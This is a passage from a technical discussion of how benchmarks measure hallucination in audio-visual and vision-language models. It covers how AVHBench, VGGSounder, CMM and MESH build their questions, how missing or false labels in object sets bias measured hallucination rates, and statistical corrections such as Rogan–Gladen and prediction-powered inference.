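The table also records classes, not individual objects, so it doesn't separate two members of the same class. If a silent dog is in view while another barks off screen, "dog" is listed as both seen and heard, and "Is the dog making a sound?" has no clear answer. This happens most often with people, because many videos show one person while a narrator speaks. The evaluator can ask "Is the person on screen speaking?" instead, or leave out questions about people for clips with a voice-over.

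### Which error spoils which question

An error in either list moves an object into the wrong group:

| Error | Where the dog belongs | Where it ends up | Wrong answer in the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses a barking dog | seen and heard | heard but unseen | "Is the dog visible?" No |
| Detector misses a silent dog | seen but silent | neither | "Is the dog visible?" No |
| Detector reports a dog in a clip without one | neither | seen but silent | "Is the dog visible?" Yes |
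| Detector reports a dog while the real one barks off screen | heard but unseen | seen and heard | "Is the dog visible?" Yes |
| Sound label omits the bark of a visible dog | seen and heard | seen but silent | "Is the dog making a sound?" No |
| Sound label omits an off-screen bark | heard but unseen | neither | "Is the dog making a sound?" No |

Detector errors never make the answer key wrong for a sound question, but they can make the question easier than intended. Suppose the detector reports a dog in a quiet clip that has no dog. "No" is still the right answer to "Is the dog making a sound?", but there is no visible dog to mislead the model, so the model's score on silent objects comes out too high.

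Missed objects raise the error rate most in the heard-but-unseen group, because it is usually small. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 labelled sound sources, 750 visible and 250 off screen. A detector that misses 10% of the visible ones wrongly adds 75 objects to the heard-but-unseen group. The group then has 325 members, and the answer key is wrong for 23% of them.

A visual detector cannot fix a missing sound label. It may find the dog in every frame, but if the label leaves out the bark, the answer key will still list the dog as silent. In the kitchen clip, we cannot tell from the label "dog barking" whether the refrigerator is humming. Somebody has to listen to the clip, or the evaluator has to run an audio model and have people check its output.

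### Missing sounds in VGGSound

VGGSound gives each clip only one label, and the missing labels made models look much worse than they were. Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) re-labelled the test set for *VGGSounder* and measured how often at least one of a model's predicted classes was on the clip's list of labels. For Gemini 1.5 Pro with both picture and sound, the new human labels raised this share by 27.6 percentage points. A longer list can only raise the score, so a small part of the gain could be luck. But labels that software added by rule, such as "cattle mooing" for every clip labelled "cow lowing", raised it by only 2.1 points. Most of the gain therefore came from sounds and objects that people found in the clips.

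The new labels are a good source of questions about things that are heard but not seen, but a poor source of silent objects. Only a tiny fraction of the labels are for things that are visible but not audible, such as sea waves in a clip where they can't be heard, because the labels still come from VGGSound's list of sound classes. To find silent objects, an evaluator needs a detector, a tagger or a separate round of human labelling.

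*VGGSounder* also marks clips with background music, a voice-over or still images, and 40% of the clips have at least one of these. Questions about a speaking person are risky in clips marked for voice-over. Questions about instruments are risky in clips marked for background music, since a guitar in the soundtrack may have nothing to do with the one in the picture.

The labels probably still contain errors. Paid annotators worked through batches of 20 clips, two of which experts had already labelled. Zverev and colleagues rejected a batch only if its F1 score on those two clips was below 25%, which is a lenient standard. They then combined the annotators' answers with Dawid–Skene, a method that gives more weight to annotators who seem more reliable.

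### How AVHBench builds its questions

AVHBench turns three of the four groups into yes/no questions. Kim and colleagues took their clips from the test sets of two video collections: AudioCaps, whose captions describe the soundtrack, and VALOR, whose captions describe both picture and sound. Tags from RAM++ supplied information missing from the captions, and GPT-4 sorted the objects into the four groups.

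GPT-4's prompt contained three examples worked out by people and a rule for visibility. GPT-4 was to treat an object from the caption as in view if it also appeared among the tags, and as out of view otherwise.

This rule leads to the errors described above. If the tagger misses a barking dog, GPT-4 will list the dog as off screen. If the tagger tags an object that isn't there, GPT-4 will probably list it as visible and silent, since the caption mentions no sound from it. In an example from Kim and colleagues, RAM++ tagged a plane in a video without one, and the plane appeared among the silent objects until an annotator removed it.

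A program filled the sorted objects into fixed question templates:

| Task | Question | Answer "Yes" | Answer "No" | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does sound mislead vision? | Is the dog visible in the video? | seen and heard | heard but unseen | 1,136 |
| Does vision mislead hearing? | Is the dog making sound in the audio? | seen and heard | seen but silent | 2,290 |
| Do sound and picture match? | Does the audio fit the video? | original soundtrack | soundtrack from another clip | 1,876 |

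Every object in the first task is audible, whether the answer is "Yes" or "No", so hearing a dog does not help a model decide whether the dog is in view. Every object in the second task is visible, although a model may still guess that some, such as furniture, are silent. In AVHBench's fourth task, the model describes what it sees and hears, and GPT-4 compares the description with a reference caption.

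Selvakumar and colleagues object that a model can often answer AVHBench's questions from one modality. That is true, but it suits the first two tasks. A model should need only the picture to say whether a dog is visible, and the task tests whether the soundtrack causes it to answer wrongly. AVHBench is less suited to testing whether a model can combine picture and sound, for example to work out which of two visible dogs is barking.

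#### Swapped soundtracks

Off-screen sounds are too rare in ordinary clips for a benchmark, so Kim and colleagues also made synthetic videos for AVHBench by replacing one clip's soundtrack with another's. A kitchen scene with traffic noise, for instance, has both silent objects and unseen sound sources. AVHBench has 1,106 original videos and 1,030 synthetic ones.

Swapping soundtracks at random does not always produce a mismatch. If both clips show a man talking, the new soundtrack may fit the picture, but the answer key will still label them a mismatch. Swapping only between clips that share no visible or audible class reduces this risk, provided the lists of visible and audible classes are fairly complete. Swapped clips are also stranger than most real videos, so a model's error rate on them reflects how it handles conflicting evidence and may be higher than its error rate in normal use.

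#### Human checks

Annotators checked AVHBench at two points. After GPT-4 sorted the objects, they watched the clips, corrected the lists and reviewed one another's work. After the program wrote the questions, three annotators verified the answers. The first checked the machine-made answers. The second checked a version in which about 10% of the answers were deliberately wrong, and corrected nearly all of those errors. The third answered the questions from scratch. A majority vote determined the final answers, and all three annotators agreed on 94.4% of the questions.

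People corrected about 20% of the answers in total. A similar benchmark without human checks could therefore have wrong answers for about one in five questions, which would make small differences between models meaningless.

Kim and colleagues used the pipeline without human checks to make 87,624 training questions. Training on these questions, together with extra training on sounds, raised the accuracy of Video-LLaMA, an early audio-visual model, from 50.1% to 83.9% on the visibility questions. Part of the gain may be real improvement, but because the same pipeline generated both the training and test questions, the model may also have learned which objects the pipeline tends to label as off screen.

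#### Number of questions

The introduction to the AVHBench paper gives 5,816 questions and 1,238 reference captions, while its statistics table gives 5,302 and 1,106. The smaller number of questions appears to be the one in use. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (Ma and Lin, 2026) reports 5,302 questions in its evaluation files, with the same number per task as in the table above. Those questions refer to 2,092 different videos, fewer than the 2,136 in the AVHBench paper. Anyone who reports a score on AVHBench should state how many questions it covers.

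### CMM's filter for conflicting clips

*The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (Leng, Xing and colleagues, 2024) introduces CMM, a benchmark of 1,200 clips in six parts of 200 clips each. Each clip has two questions, one about something present and one about something absent. Two parts cover the same conflicts as AVHBench, one with silent objects and the other with unseen sound sources.

To find objects that were visible but silent, Leng and colleagues used InternVL2, a vision-language model, to list the objects in the video frames. They used LLaMA 3, a language model, to extract the sound-making objects from the AudioCaps caption. If a visible object had no matching sound, the clip became a candidate for a question such as "Did you hear hammer hitting in the audio?" People then reviewed the candidates. The team also looked for clips in which an object from the audio caption was missing from the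 picture, and reviewed those by hand too. People also wrote the "Yes" questions.

Some machine errors do little harm. If InternVL2 misses a hammer, the clip never becomes a candidate for a silent-hammer question, and the benchmark loses one question. But when the team searches for unseen sources, the same mistake makes a visible hammer look off screen, and a reviewer has to catch it. Short captions cause the same kind of problem for sound. If the caption leaves out the hammering, the hammer is wrongly made a candidate for the silent group.

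CMM reports two scores instead of a single accuracy:

perception accuracy = correct "Yes" answers ÷ questions whose answer is "Yes"

hallucination resistance = correct "No" answers ÷ questions whose answer is "No"

The results for GroundingGPT, one of the tested models, show why both scores are necessary. On the silent-object part, it scored 99.5% for perception and 1.0% for resistance because it answered "Yes" to almost every question.

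### Choosing objects that are really absent

A benchmark also needs questions about objects that are neither visible nor audible. These are easiest to get by applying one of POPE's three sampling rules, but the classes most likely to cause a model to hallucinate are also the most likely to be present but unlabelled.

Leng and colleagues measured how strongly two things go together by counting captions:

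co-occurrence = captions that mention both ÷ (captions that mention the first + captions that mention the second)

If 100 captions mention a dog, 60 mention a lead and 40 mention both, the co-occurrence score is 40 ÷ (100 + 60), or 0.25. The highest possible score is 0.5, for two things that always appear together. In tests with three models, hallucinated answers had higher co-occurrence scores than correct ones. CMM therefore includes questions such as "Did you see a tree in the video?" for clips in which birds sing but no tree is in view. Captions often leave out background trees, so such a question is reliable only if someone has watched the clip to check that no tree is visible.

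#### Objects from a different kind of place

MESH avoids most of this risk by choosing absent objects that belong in places not shown in the clip. Yang and colleagues used Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, to name the location of each scene, and people corrected and standardized the names. For each question, a program picked a location from other clips that was absent from this one. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, then named five objects that belong in that location and would be out of place in the clip. When the clip showed a living room and the program picked a classroom, its suggestions included a whiteboard and a teacher's podium.

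The main text of the paper describes the last step differently. In that version, the absent objects come from the human annotations of clips set in other places, excluding objects that appear in many kinds of place. Both versions have the advantage that the object is probably absent even if the clip's own labels are very incomplete. For example, an annotator may overlook a chair in a living room, but living rooms rarely contain podiums.

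However, these questions are easy, because a model can recognise a living room and infer that it has no podium without looking for one. GPT-4o answered 92.6% of MESH's yes/no object questions correctly, and LLaVA-Video-72B answered 90.3%. Yang and colleagues class all of these questions as basic. The "Yes" questions are also made easier by giving the models 32 frames centred on the moment when the object appears. A high score therefore does not show that a model would avoid reporting an oven in a kitchen without one.

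Yang and colleagues also applied the method to UCF101, a collection of short action videos without object labels. GPT-4o, rather than a detector, listed the locations and objects in each video, and people checked the lists. For this dataset, the detector YOLO only drew boxes around people, for questions about their clothes. Six models scored between 86.8% and 99.2% on the object questions.

On videos made by joining four or five UCF101 videos, scores on the object questions ranged from 70.5% to 96.9%. Each combined video shows several places, so a model has more to search through and cannot rule out as many objects from the setting alone. The evaluator also has fewer places to draw absent objects from.

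#### A procedure for harder questions

An evaluator who wants difficult questions with reliable answers can combine these approaches:

1. List classes that often appear with the objects or sounds in the clip, such as "oven" for a kitchen.
2. Remove any class that the labels or captions mention under another name, or that a listed object implies. A clip with a dog also contains an animal.
3. Remove audible classes. An off-screen dog belongs among the heard-but-unseen questions, which test for a different error.
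4. Run the detector on closely spaced frames and remove every class that it reports even with a very low score, as in *DASH*.
5. Have someone watch the whole clip and confirm that the remaining objects are absent.
6. Add some easy questions in the style of MESH, and report their scores separately.

Step 4 affects the test's difficulty as well as its accuracy. Detectors often give low but noticeable scores to objects that resemble the one in question, and a model might make the same mistake. Discarding clips with these scores removes some of the best questions, so an evaluator with enough time should have a person review them instead.

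"Yes" and "No" answers should also be balanced within each class. If the correct answer is "Yes" in nine of the ten questions about refrigerators, a model can do well on them by always answering "Yes", even if answers are evenly split across the whole benchmark. The evaluator can fix this by asking about refrigerators equally often in clips with and without one.

### What recent models get wrong

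Most of the recent results for these questions come from small open models released in 2025, which are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. The results are better evidence of what kinds of error the questions can detect than of how common those errors are today.

Selvakumar and colleagues describe a scene in which an ambulance siren sounds off screen while a car and a woman walking a dog are visible but silent. When prompted to describe the video and audio, models tend to include engine noise and barking and omit the siren. The team tested this on 500 AudioCaps videos, half of them with swapped soundtracks. Qwen2.5-Omni, an open audio-visual model, scored 60% for describing sounds correctly on the original videos and 23% on the swapped ones. Its internal representation of the swapped soundtracks still encoded many of the sounds. When the team translated that representation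 into words, the result scored 61%.

Seth and colleagues found similar problems in first-person videos. Qwen2.5-Omni correctly answered 27.3% of questions about absent sounds that the camera wearer's actions might have made, and 39.5% of questions about absent background sounds. The wording may explain some of these errors, because around half of the benchmark's questions take a form like "Where is the hissing sound coming from?", which implies that there is one. The answer key is also uncertain, because the benchmark could count a real hiss as absent if the machine-written captions it relies on left it out.

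#### Measuring the influence of each modality

When a model answers a question about a silent dog incorrectly, the picture may have misled it, or it may simply be bad at recognizing sounds. The evaluator can check by asking again with only the modality that the question concerns. Kim and colleagues did this with VideoLLaMA2. Its accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.7% on visibility questions without the soundtrack, and from 74.2% to 79.8% on sound questions without the picture. The unneeded modality therefore lowered accuracy by more than 5 percentage points on each task, and the remaining errors had other causes.

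Ma and Lin developed a more precise test from pairs of clips. For the question "Is there a cello sound?", they take clip A, where the answer is "Yes", and clip B, where it is "No". They combine each clip's image with each clip's sound, which gives four versions, and record how strongly the model prefers "Yes" in each. Suppose the preferences are as follows, with positive numbers favouring "Yes":

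| | Sound from A (cello) | Sound from B (no cello) |
|---|---|---|
| Image from A | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Image from B | 0.5 | −1.0 |

Changing the sound from A to B lowers the preference by 1.5 with either image. Changing the image also lowers it by 1.5 with either sound. The image's share of the total effect is

1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 1.5) = 0.5

although it should be 0 for a question about sound. The real models came close to this example. The share was 0.48 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.55 for MiniCPM-o 2.6 on questions about music videos. The test does not need an object set, but it does need two clips with reliable and opposite answers to the same question.

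Ma and Lin then trained a version of Qwen2.5-Omni on such combinations, where the correct answer always matched the modality the question asked about. On new questions about sounds, the image's share fell from 0.56 to 0.22. On AVHBench, the model's accuracy on questions about whether a visible object makes a sound rose from 61.9% to 67.7% after this training, and to 73.2% after a further round of reinforcement learning (training by reward).

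These gains look like a drop in hallucination, but they are not. If half the questions have the answer "Yes", the accuracy on "No" questions follows from the published figures:

accuracy on "No" = overall accuracy − share of "Yes" answers + 50%

Applying this formula, or subtracting the published accuracy on audible objects where the paper gives it, separates the two kinds of error:

| Version of the model | Audible objects it heard | Silent objects it wrongly heard | Visible objects it saw | Unseen objects it wrongly saw |
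|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 49% | 25% | 80% | 17% |
| After the training | 62% | 26% | 80% | 16% |
| After reinforcement learning | 75% | 29% | 86% | 22% |

The final model notices many more real sounds, but it also reports slightly more sounds from silent objects, and more unseen objects as visible. A benchmark that gives only overall accuracy on "hallucination" questions would not show the increase in these errors.

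MiniCPM-o 2.6 made the opposite error. By the same calculation, it wrongly reported only 6% of the unseen objects as visible but missed 42% of the visible ones. One likely reason is that Ma and Lin gave it a single frame from the middle of each video, while the answer key covers the whole clip.

Differences in setup also make it hard to compare scores from different papers. Ma and Lin list the accuracy that five other research groups reported for Qwen2.5-Omni on AVHBench's sound questions before applying their own improvements. These baselines range from 66.7% to 77.4%, a wider gap than most of the improvements. The groups may have used different model sizes, prompts or numbers of frames, so an evaluator should run every model in a comparison with the same settings.

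## How errors in the object set change hallucination rates

Objects missing from an object set raise the measured hallucination rate, and objects wrongly included lower it. The miss rate, m, is the share of a model's correct mentions whose objects are missing from the set. The false-support rate, f, is the share of the model's hallucinated mentions whose objects the set wrongly lists. An evaluator who knows both rates can calculate how far the measured hallucination rate is from the true one.

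### The measured rate for captions

Let h be the true share of a model's object mentions that are hallucinated. The metric catches all of these except the share f, and it wrongly adds a share m of the correct mentions:

measured rate = h(1 − f) + (1 − h)m

Suppose a model makes 1,000 mentions, with h = 10%, m = 30% and f = 5%:

| | Mentions | Counted as hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 100 | 95 |
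| Correct | 900 | 270 |
| Total | 1,000 | 365 |

The measured rate is 36.5%, more than three times the true rate. Almost three quarters of the apparent hallucinations are objects that are in the clips.

Missed objects cause most of the error in the measured hallucination rate because this model makes nine correct mentions for every hallucinated one. The false-support rate would have to be 27% to cancel out a miss rate of 3%.

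The same formula can be written as

measured rate = m + h(1 − m − f)

In this example, the measured rate is 30% plus 0.65 times the true rate. A model that never hallucinated would still score 30%. Halving a model's true rate from 10% to 5% would lower its measured rate only from 36.5% to 33.3%.

Detector misses inflate CHAIRs, the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, more as captions get longer. If the detector misses each object independently with probability m, a caption with n correct mentions and no hallucinations still has a 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ chance of being counted as hallucinated. With m = 10%, this is 27% for three mentions and 65% for ten. Misses tend to cluster in dark or cluttered clips, so the real figures should be somewhat lower.

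### When a better model scores worse

If all models had the same m and f, the measured rates would be wrong but the models would usually keep their order. The trouble is that m depends on what each model chooses to mention. Compare a terse model with a detailed one that hallucinates less:

| | Terse model | Detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination rate (h) | 10% | 6% |
| Miss rate (m) | 10% | 35% |
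| False-support rate (f) | 5% | 5% |
| Real hallucinations counted | 9.5% | 5.7% |
| Correct mentions counted as hallucinated | 9.0% | 32.9% |
| Measured rate | 18.5% | 38.6% |

The detailed model is more accurate, but its measured hallucination rate is twice as high. A much smaller difference in miss rate would also reverse the order, since the detailed model scores worse once its miss rate exceeds 13.6%, 3.6 points above the terse model's.

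Differences this large can easily arise when models mention objects of different sizes. Suppose a detector finds 95% of large objects, such as dogs and refrigerators, and 60% of small ones, such as cups. If 90% of a model's correct mentions are of large objects, the detector misses 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%, or 8.5%, of the objects correctly mentioned. If only half are, it misses 22.5%. This assumes that the detector finds the cups a model mentions as often as other cups. In practice, the model probably tends to mention larger, sharper cups, which the detector is also more likely to find, and this would lower the miss rates.

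Video models differ widely in how much they describe. *Omni-Captioner* (Ma, Xu et al., 2025) lists the shares of events that several models missed or hallucinated on one set of audio-visual clips. VideoLLaMA2-7B missed 56.8% and hallucinated 8.9%, while Qwen2.5-Omni-7B missed 26.3% and hallucinated 21.7%. The paper's own model, also called Omni-Captioner and trained from Qwen2.5-Omni, improved on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B in both measures, missing 17.8% and hallucinating 10.9%. A model can therefore be both more detailed and more accurate than another, and an object set that covers only obvious objects could hide the improvement.

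However, more detailed captions often contain more hallucinations. Ma and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's longer captions contained more correct details but also more false ones. A high measured hallucination rate for a model that writes long captions may come from real hallucinations, objects missing from the ground-truth set, or both.

One check is to recompute the hallucination rate using only classes that the detector finds reliably, say those with a recall above 90%. If a model that writes detailed descriptions no longer has a higher rate than other models, objects missed by the detector are a likely reason for the original difference. The restricted rate shouldn't replace the main one, because it also leaves out real hallucinations of small objects.

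### Mentions outside the detector's vocabulary

If a model mentions a guitar, a detector trained on COCO can't confirm or rule it out, because COCO has no guitar class. The evaluator can ignore mentions of objects outside the detector's classes, as CHAIR does, or count them as hallucinations because the object set doesn't contain them. This choice can change the hallucination rate more than any detector setting.

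Suppose a model makes 100 mentions. Sixty are of classes the detector knows, and three of those are hallucinated. The other 40 are of other objects, and six of those are hallucinated. The true rate is 9%. Even if the detector makes no errors on its own classes, neither method gives the right answer:

- Ignoring the 40 mentions gives 3/60, or 5%.
- Counting them all as hallucinations gives 43/100, or 43%.

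Counting every mention of an object outside the detector's list as a hallucination treats the detector as if it had a 100% miss rate for those objects, so the result mostly reflects how often a model uses words outside the list. For example, a model with 60 mentions of listed objects, three of them counted as hallucinations, would score 3/60, or 5%. Ten additional mentions of unlisted objects would raise its score to 13/70, or 19%, whether or not those ten were correct.

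Ignoring mentions of objects outside the detector's classes is the better choice, but it misses some hallucinations. If the detector has no guitar class, a model could invent a guitar in every clip without affecting its score. The evaluator should therefore describe the result as a rate for the detector's classes and report the share of mentions left out. In the example, the true rate for all mentions could be from 3%, if all 40 ignored mentions were correct, to 43%, if none were. Checking a random sample of the 40 by hand narrows this range quickly.

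Yes/no tests avoid the problem because the evaluator chooses which objects to ask about.

### Evidence from image captions

The studies in the rest of this discussion used still images. The same formulas apply to video, but the numbers may not.

Rohrbach and colleagues did not say how much CHAIR's rates rose when they left out either the object annotations or the reference captions. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, provide figures from which the size of the effect can be estimated. They had five models describe COCO images and used the object annotations alone to decide which objects were present. They then checked how many of the resulting hallucinations CHAIR also counted. CHAIR accepts objects named in the reference captions too, so it counted fewer:

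| Model | Hallucination rate, annotations only | Share of these that CHAIR accepts | Difference in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 28.2% | 8% | 2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8.9% | 26% | 2.3 points |
| InternVL3-8B | 7.0% | 31% | 2.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6% | 32% | 2.1 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 5.7% | 36% | 2.1 points |

The last column is the product of the other two. It is approximate because those columns come from different samples of captions, and some accepted mentions may still be wrong. But it is nearly constant, as the formula predicts for a steady miss rate of 2–3%. That miss rate accounts for over a third of the newest model's apparent hallucinations, but only a small share of LLaVA-1.5's.

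### ALOHa: adding DETR to reference captions

Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, built a caption metric that uses DETR in the way an evaluator of video might, as an addition to existing descriptions. It works like this:

1. GPT-3.5 extracts the visible objects from the model's caption and from the human reference captions, along with their descriptions, such as "black cat".
2. DETR runs on the image, and its detections join the reference objects.
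3. A program adds a plain version of each described reference object. A caption that mentions a "shirt" then matches a reference to a "white shirt", but a "purple shirt" doesn't match fully.
4. A text-embedding model rates how similar each caption object is to each reference object, from 0 to 1.
5. The Hungarian algorithm, which DETR also uses in training, finds the pairing with the highest total similarity.

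Each object's score is the similarity between the two items in its pair, and a low score suggests a hallucination. The caption's score is the lowest of its objects' scores.

In the paper's examples, the reference list sometimes omits objects that are present and sometimes includes objects that the captions don't support. A correct mention of a "cloudy sky" scored only 0.45 because the references were incomplete. A wrong mention of a "round wooden table" scored 0.74 because GPT-3.5 had added an unsupported "dining table" to the list.

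ALOHa's main advantage over CHAIR is its open vocabulary. Petryk and colleagues tested both on captions with one object word swapped for a wrong one. When the swapped words were COCO classes, CHAIR identified the wrong object in 79.0% of the captions and ALOHa in 40.0%. When the words came from a list based on 600 classes, CHAIR identified only 14.4% and ALOHa 45.2%. A metric that checks only a fixed list of words can therefore miss many hallucinations.

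To measure what the detections contribute, the team used 400 machine-written captions of COCO images in which experts had marked the wrong words. The table gives the share of faulty captions in which ALOHa's lowest-scoring object was a real hallucination. It also gives average precision, which here measures how well the scores separate faulty captions from correct ones:

| Reference objects from | Hallucinated object identified | Average precision |
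|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 19.55% | 48.40 |
| Captions and human object labels | 19.55% | 47.86 |
| Captions and DETR | 20.30% | 48.62 |
| Captions, human labels and DETR | 21.05% | 48.78 |

The first measure covers about 133 captions, so each caption accounts for about 0.75 points. ALOHa identified one more hallucination when DETR was added, and another when human labels were added as well. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

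Detections are more useful when the existing labels name few of the objects present. COCO's five reference captions per image already name most of the objects a model is likely to mention. If the captions leave a miss rate of 3% and a detector finds 80% of the missing objects, the miss rate falls by only 2.4 points, to 0.6%. If a clip's only label is "dog barking" and the miss rate is 70%, the same detector lowers it by 56 points, to 14%. Many of the marked errors concern actions, numbers or positions, which can't be checked against a list of objects.

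Petryk and colleagues warn against relying on detections alone. They say that when reference captions are missing or poor, ALOHa does worse than CLIPScore, which compares the whole caption with the image and needs no references. Their table doesn't include a version that uses only detections, although someone evaluating captions for VGGSound would be close to that situation.

### The measured rate for yes/no questions

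In a test like POPE, objects that the detector misses can become "absent" objects, with "No" recorded as the right answer. Let e be the share of these objects that are in fact present. Let a be how often the model answers "Yes" for objects that are really absent, and b how often it does so for objects that are present. Then

measured false-yes rate = (1 − e)a + eb

Suppose e is 10%. A model with a = 5% and b = 95% has a measured hallucination rate of 14.0%, and a model with a = 8% and b = 60% has a measured rate of 13.2%. The second model hallucinates more and overlooks far more objects, but its measured rate is slightly lower.

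The value of e depends on how common the object is. Suppose 400 of 1,000 kitchen clips show an oven, and a detector finds it in 80% of those clips and falsely reports one in 1% of the rest. The detector misses the oven in 80 clips and correctly reports none in 594, so e is 80/674, or 12%. If only 20 of the clips showed a surfboard, a detector with the same error rates would miss four, and e would be 0.4%. Adversarial questions therefore have some of the least reliable answers.

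COCO's human labels also miss objects more often in POPE's popular and adversarial questions than in its random ones. When Neuhaus and Hein rechecked the questions labeled "No", they found the object in the image for 0.3% of the random questions, 2.6% of the popular ones and 2.2% of the adversarial ones.

Even so few labeling errors matter if the model rarely hallucinates. Augustin and colleagues found that PaliGemma, an open vision-language model, answered "Yes" to 137 of the 4,500 POPE questions labeled "No". When people rechecked the images for those 137 questions, they found that 35 did contain the object and 31 were ambiguous. Only 71 of the apparent hallucinations, about half, were clearly wrong.

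These results also show why b can't be estimated from the model's "Yes" rate on labelled objects. Neuhaus and Hein's error rates imply that about 77 of the 4,500 objects were present and that PaliGemma answered "Yes" for roughly 45% of them, compared with 87% of objects correctly labelled as present. Objects that annotators overlook are usually hard for models to detect too. The same is probably true of objects that detectors miss, which somewhat limits the error in the measured hallucination rate.

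Label errors matter less when the questions are harder, provided people check the labels. Augustin and colleagues also built DASH-B, a test with human-checked labels made from images that had misled other models. LLaVA-OneVision wrongly answered "Yes" to 39.9% of the DASH-B questions whose correct answer was "No", compared with 4.2% on POPE. If wrong labels accounted for one percentage point of each rate, they would make up about a quarter of the apparent errors on POPE but only about a fortieth on DASH-B.

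#### How corrected labels changed the rankings

Neuhaus and Hein compared 17 open models on POPE before and after correcting its labels and removing ambiguous questions. They ranked the models by F1 score, averaged over the three question types. These are some of the largest changes, along with the new leader:

| Model | Rank before | Rank after | Share of "Yes" answers before |
|---|---|---|---|
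| InternVL2.5-26B | 1 | 10 | 54.0% |
| Ovis2-4B | 3 | 1 | 46.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 4 | 12 | 52.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Llama version) | 7 | 16 | 52.2% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 | 2 | 43.7% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 14 | 4 | 41.2% |

The top twelve models had been within 1.4 points of each other, so small changes in score were enough to reorder them. Models that often answered "Yes" mostly fell in the ranking, because most of the wrong labels were on questions labeled "Yes". For example, a model that mistook a scooter for a motorcycle had been marked correct. Rankings by precision and by recall changed much less than the ranking by F1.

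The corrections to POPE's labels also raised the number of false "Yes" answers on some questions and lowered it on others. For InternVL2.5-26B, the number rose from 60 to 111 on the random questions, where nearly all the corrections changed "Yes" labels to "No". It fell from 361 to 317 on the adversarial questions because more of the objects labeled absent were actually present. False detections in an object set would cause errors like those in POPE's "Yes" questions, so an evaluator should check both the "Yes" and "No" questions in a test.

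#### POPE with machine-made labels

Li and colleagues used SEEM's labels to rebuild POPE on COCO and on two image question-answering datasets, A-OKVQA and GQA. On COCO, the models kept the same order by accuracy as with human labels, but not by hallucination. The false-yes rates follow from their published accuracy and recall:

| COCO questions | InstructBLIP, human labels | InstructBLIP, SEEM | MiniGPT-4, human labels | MiniGPT-4, SEEM |
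|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.5% | 22.9% | 27.0% | 16.9% |
| Popular | 31.2% | 53.6% | 45.8% | 29.5% |
| Adversarial | 44.6% | 71.1% | 50.1% | 40.1% |

InstructBLIP hallucinated less than MiniGPT-4 on all three question types with human labels, but more on all three with SEEM's labels. Overall accuracy doesn't show this reversal because InstructBLIP also recognised many more of the objects listed as present.

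Missing labels can't fully explain the reversal, because they should raise both models' rates, and MiniGPT-4's fell. SEEM's finer categories also change which objects the questions cover, and MiniGPT-4 answered "Yes" less often to both kinds of SEEM-based questions.

A-OKVQA and GQA have no human-labelled version for comparison. InstructBLIP's false-yes rate was 66% on A-OKVQA's adversarial questions and 65% on GQA's, while MiniGPT-4's rates were 38% and 29%. These results show that the method runs on unlabelled images, but not that it measures hallucination correctly.

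### Correcting the measured rate

If m and f are known, the caption formula can be solved for the true rate:

h = (measured rate − m) ÷ (1 − m − f)

For the first example, this gives (0.365 − 0.30) ÷ 0.65, or 10%, which is correct.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models' answers, and estimate the graders' error rates from a human-labelled sample. An object set has the same role as the grader, since it is also used to sort outputs into right and wrong, with some errors.

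The evaluator can measure both error rates on the clips from the audit described earlier, where people have already marked which classes are visible. Those labels show which of the model's mentions are correct and which are hallucinated. The rate m is the share of correct mentions that are missing from the detector's object set, and f is the share of hallucinated mentions that the set contains. The detector's recall and precision can't replace these rates, because models mention some classes more than others and tend to hallucinate objects that detectors also report by mistake.

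The correction is valid only under certain conditions:

- The sum of m and f must be well below 1. At 1, the measured rate carries no information about h, and the formula divides by zero.
- The audited clips must resemble the test clips, and the detector's settings must be the same for both.
- Each model needs its own m and f.

Under the last condition, each model needs its own pair of rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) treats the distinction between shared and model-specific calibration as central. For the terse and detailed models above, correcting each with its own rates gives exactly the true hallucination rates, 10% and 6%. Using their average miss rate of 22.5% for both gives −5.5% for the terse model and 22.2% for the detailed one. A shared correction subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same number, so it cannot correct a wrong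 ranking.

The estimate of the miss rate m also has to be precise. If the measured rate is 36.5% and f is 5%, h is 14.0% when m is 27% but 5.6% when m is 33%. Estimating m to within 3 points takes about 900 correct mentions. An error of 3 points in f changes h by only about half a point.

Yes/no tests need a version of the formula that covers errors in both halves. Let d be the share of "present" objects that are really absent. Then

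a = ((1 − d) × measured false-yes rate − e × measured true-yes rate) ÷ (1 − d − e)

where the measured true-yes rate is the share of "Yes" answers to questions whose recorded answer is "Yes". If e = 10%, d = 5% and the measured rates are 13.5% and 85.75%, the true false-yes rate is 5%. This version assumes that a model is as likely to recognise a mislabelled object as a correctly labelled one. PaliGemma's results suggest that it isn't, so the formula will tend to correct too much.

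### Prediction-powered inference

An evaluator who has human labels for a random sample of mentions can also correct the rate without estimating m and f. Prediction-powered inference starts from the automatic result for all mentions and adjusts it by the average error in the sample:

h = measured rate on all mentions + (human rate − measured rate) in the sample

Suppose checking 10,000 mentions against the object set gives a hallucination rate of 36.5%. In a separate random sample of 500 mentions, the same check gives 37.4%, but human review gives 10.4%. The difference, 27.0 percentage points, estimates how much the object set inflates the rate. Subtracting it from 36.5% gives a corrected rate of 9.5%.

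A refinement called PPI++ weights the automatic labels to make the result as precise as possible. If the object set is poor, the weight falls towards zero and the result depends mostly on the human labels.

The table compares the methods for 500 human-labelled mentions and 10,000 others, with h = 10% and f = 5%. The figures are calculated 95% margins of error in percentage points, and they treat mentions as independent:

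| Method | m = 30% | m = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 human labels alone | ±2.6 | ±2.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±6.1 | ±2.3 |
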